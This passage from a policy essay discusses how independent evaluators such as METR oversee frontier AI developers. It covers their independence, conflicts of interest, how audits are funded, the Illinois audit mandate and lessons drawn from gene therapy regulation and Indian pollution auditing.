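The details of Anthropic's arrangement come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company at length. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what the company removed. This right is valuable because it gives readers an independent view of the company's reasons. Readers had no such view in 1999, when gene therapy companies could mark a safety report confidential.

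Access of this kind goes well beyond what the RAC had. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic were more like the RAC's, because they relied mainly on documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Evaluators who work on site can also find problems they would not have known to ask about. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but these tests cannot show whether OpenAI's staff follow the company's safety rules.

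SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

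Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism, but not the point about authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government that can give the bank orders. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which could then end the arrangement, though it would have to explain why.

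The social ties are harder to avoid. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for a developer or have friends who do. The RAC had the same problem, since gene therapists knew the most about gene therapy. It reserved a good share of its seats for lawyers, ethicists and others who had no trials of their own, and an AI panel could do the same.

Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is itself discussing work as an evaluator, but the point is sound. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, the first team's personal ties to the developer matter less.

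Deep access also creates a security risk that the RAC hardly had. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so it needs security close to theirs. METR has reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Who should pay the auditor

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier to publish findings that a developer dislikes. It has traditionally relied on donations and refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations. That helps, but donors can have interests too, so METR should say whether any of its large donors own shares in the companies it reviews. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend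 on it for money. Not depending on the company for money will be difficult for consultancies such as Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, because their income comes from clients.

Illinois will be the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer will not be able to end the audits after a bad report, but it may be able to replace the auditor if it can choose and pay its own.

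An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much an auditor's independence matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Auditing an AI developer takes more judgment than measuring smoke, so the effect might be smaller. But Illinois could copy the method cheaply by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditors itself. American drug companies already pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and they do not choose their reviewers.

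### When everyone in the company gains from a release

Penn could have told Wilson to sell his shares or leave the trial to someone else, and the university would have carried on, because gene therapy was a small part of its work. A frontier AI developer cannot separate itself from its product in this way. Its investors expect growth, its employees often own shares, and even its safety staff may gain financially when a model sells well. If it excluded everyone with a financial stake in a release, it would have almost nobody left to make the decision.

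Ownership rules therefore transfer to evaluators much better than to developers. A law could bar outside reviewers from holding shares in any frontier developer, including rivals of the one they review, and make them wait a year or two before working for one. Smaller steps are possible inside the company. For example, the people who can delay a launch could receive a fixed salary with no bonus tied to its date, though they would still know what their colleagues hoped for.

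Disclosure alone would achieve even less in AI than it did in gene therapy, because almost everyone already knows that a company profits from its own product. Wilson's financial interests were less obvious, so Gelsinger's father had good reason to ask about them.

The monitoring that Robin Fretwell Wilson proposed suits AI better. It requires that someone outside the company can see what it does after making a commitment, but nobody has to be free of conflicts of interest. A developer's computers record much of this activity automatically. Embedded evaluators could check every few weeks that the company had run the tests in its safety framework and that nobody had changed a threshold after a model crossed it.

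Evaluators would also need someone to report their findings to. METR can publish, but publication may come too late if the company is about to release a model or give it new permissions. A legislature could let evaluators report a serious breach directly to a regulator with the power to stop the model, and forbid the developer from removing them during the investigation. It could also adopt the rule that the NIH's working group proposed in 2000. Before the first substantial use of a new kind of model, the developer would respond publicly to the evaluators' recommendations and give its reasons for rejecting any of them. The regulator should decide which details must be left out of those responses because they could help an attacker.
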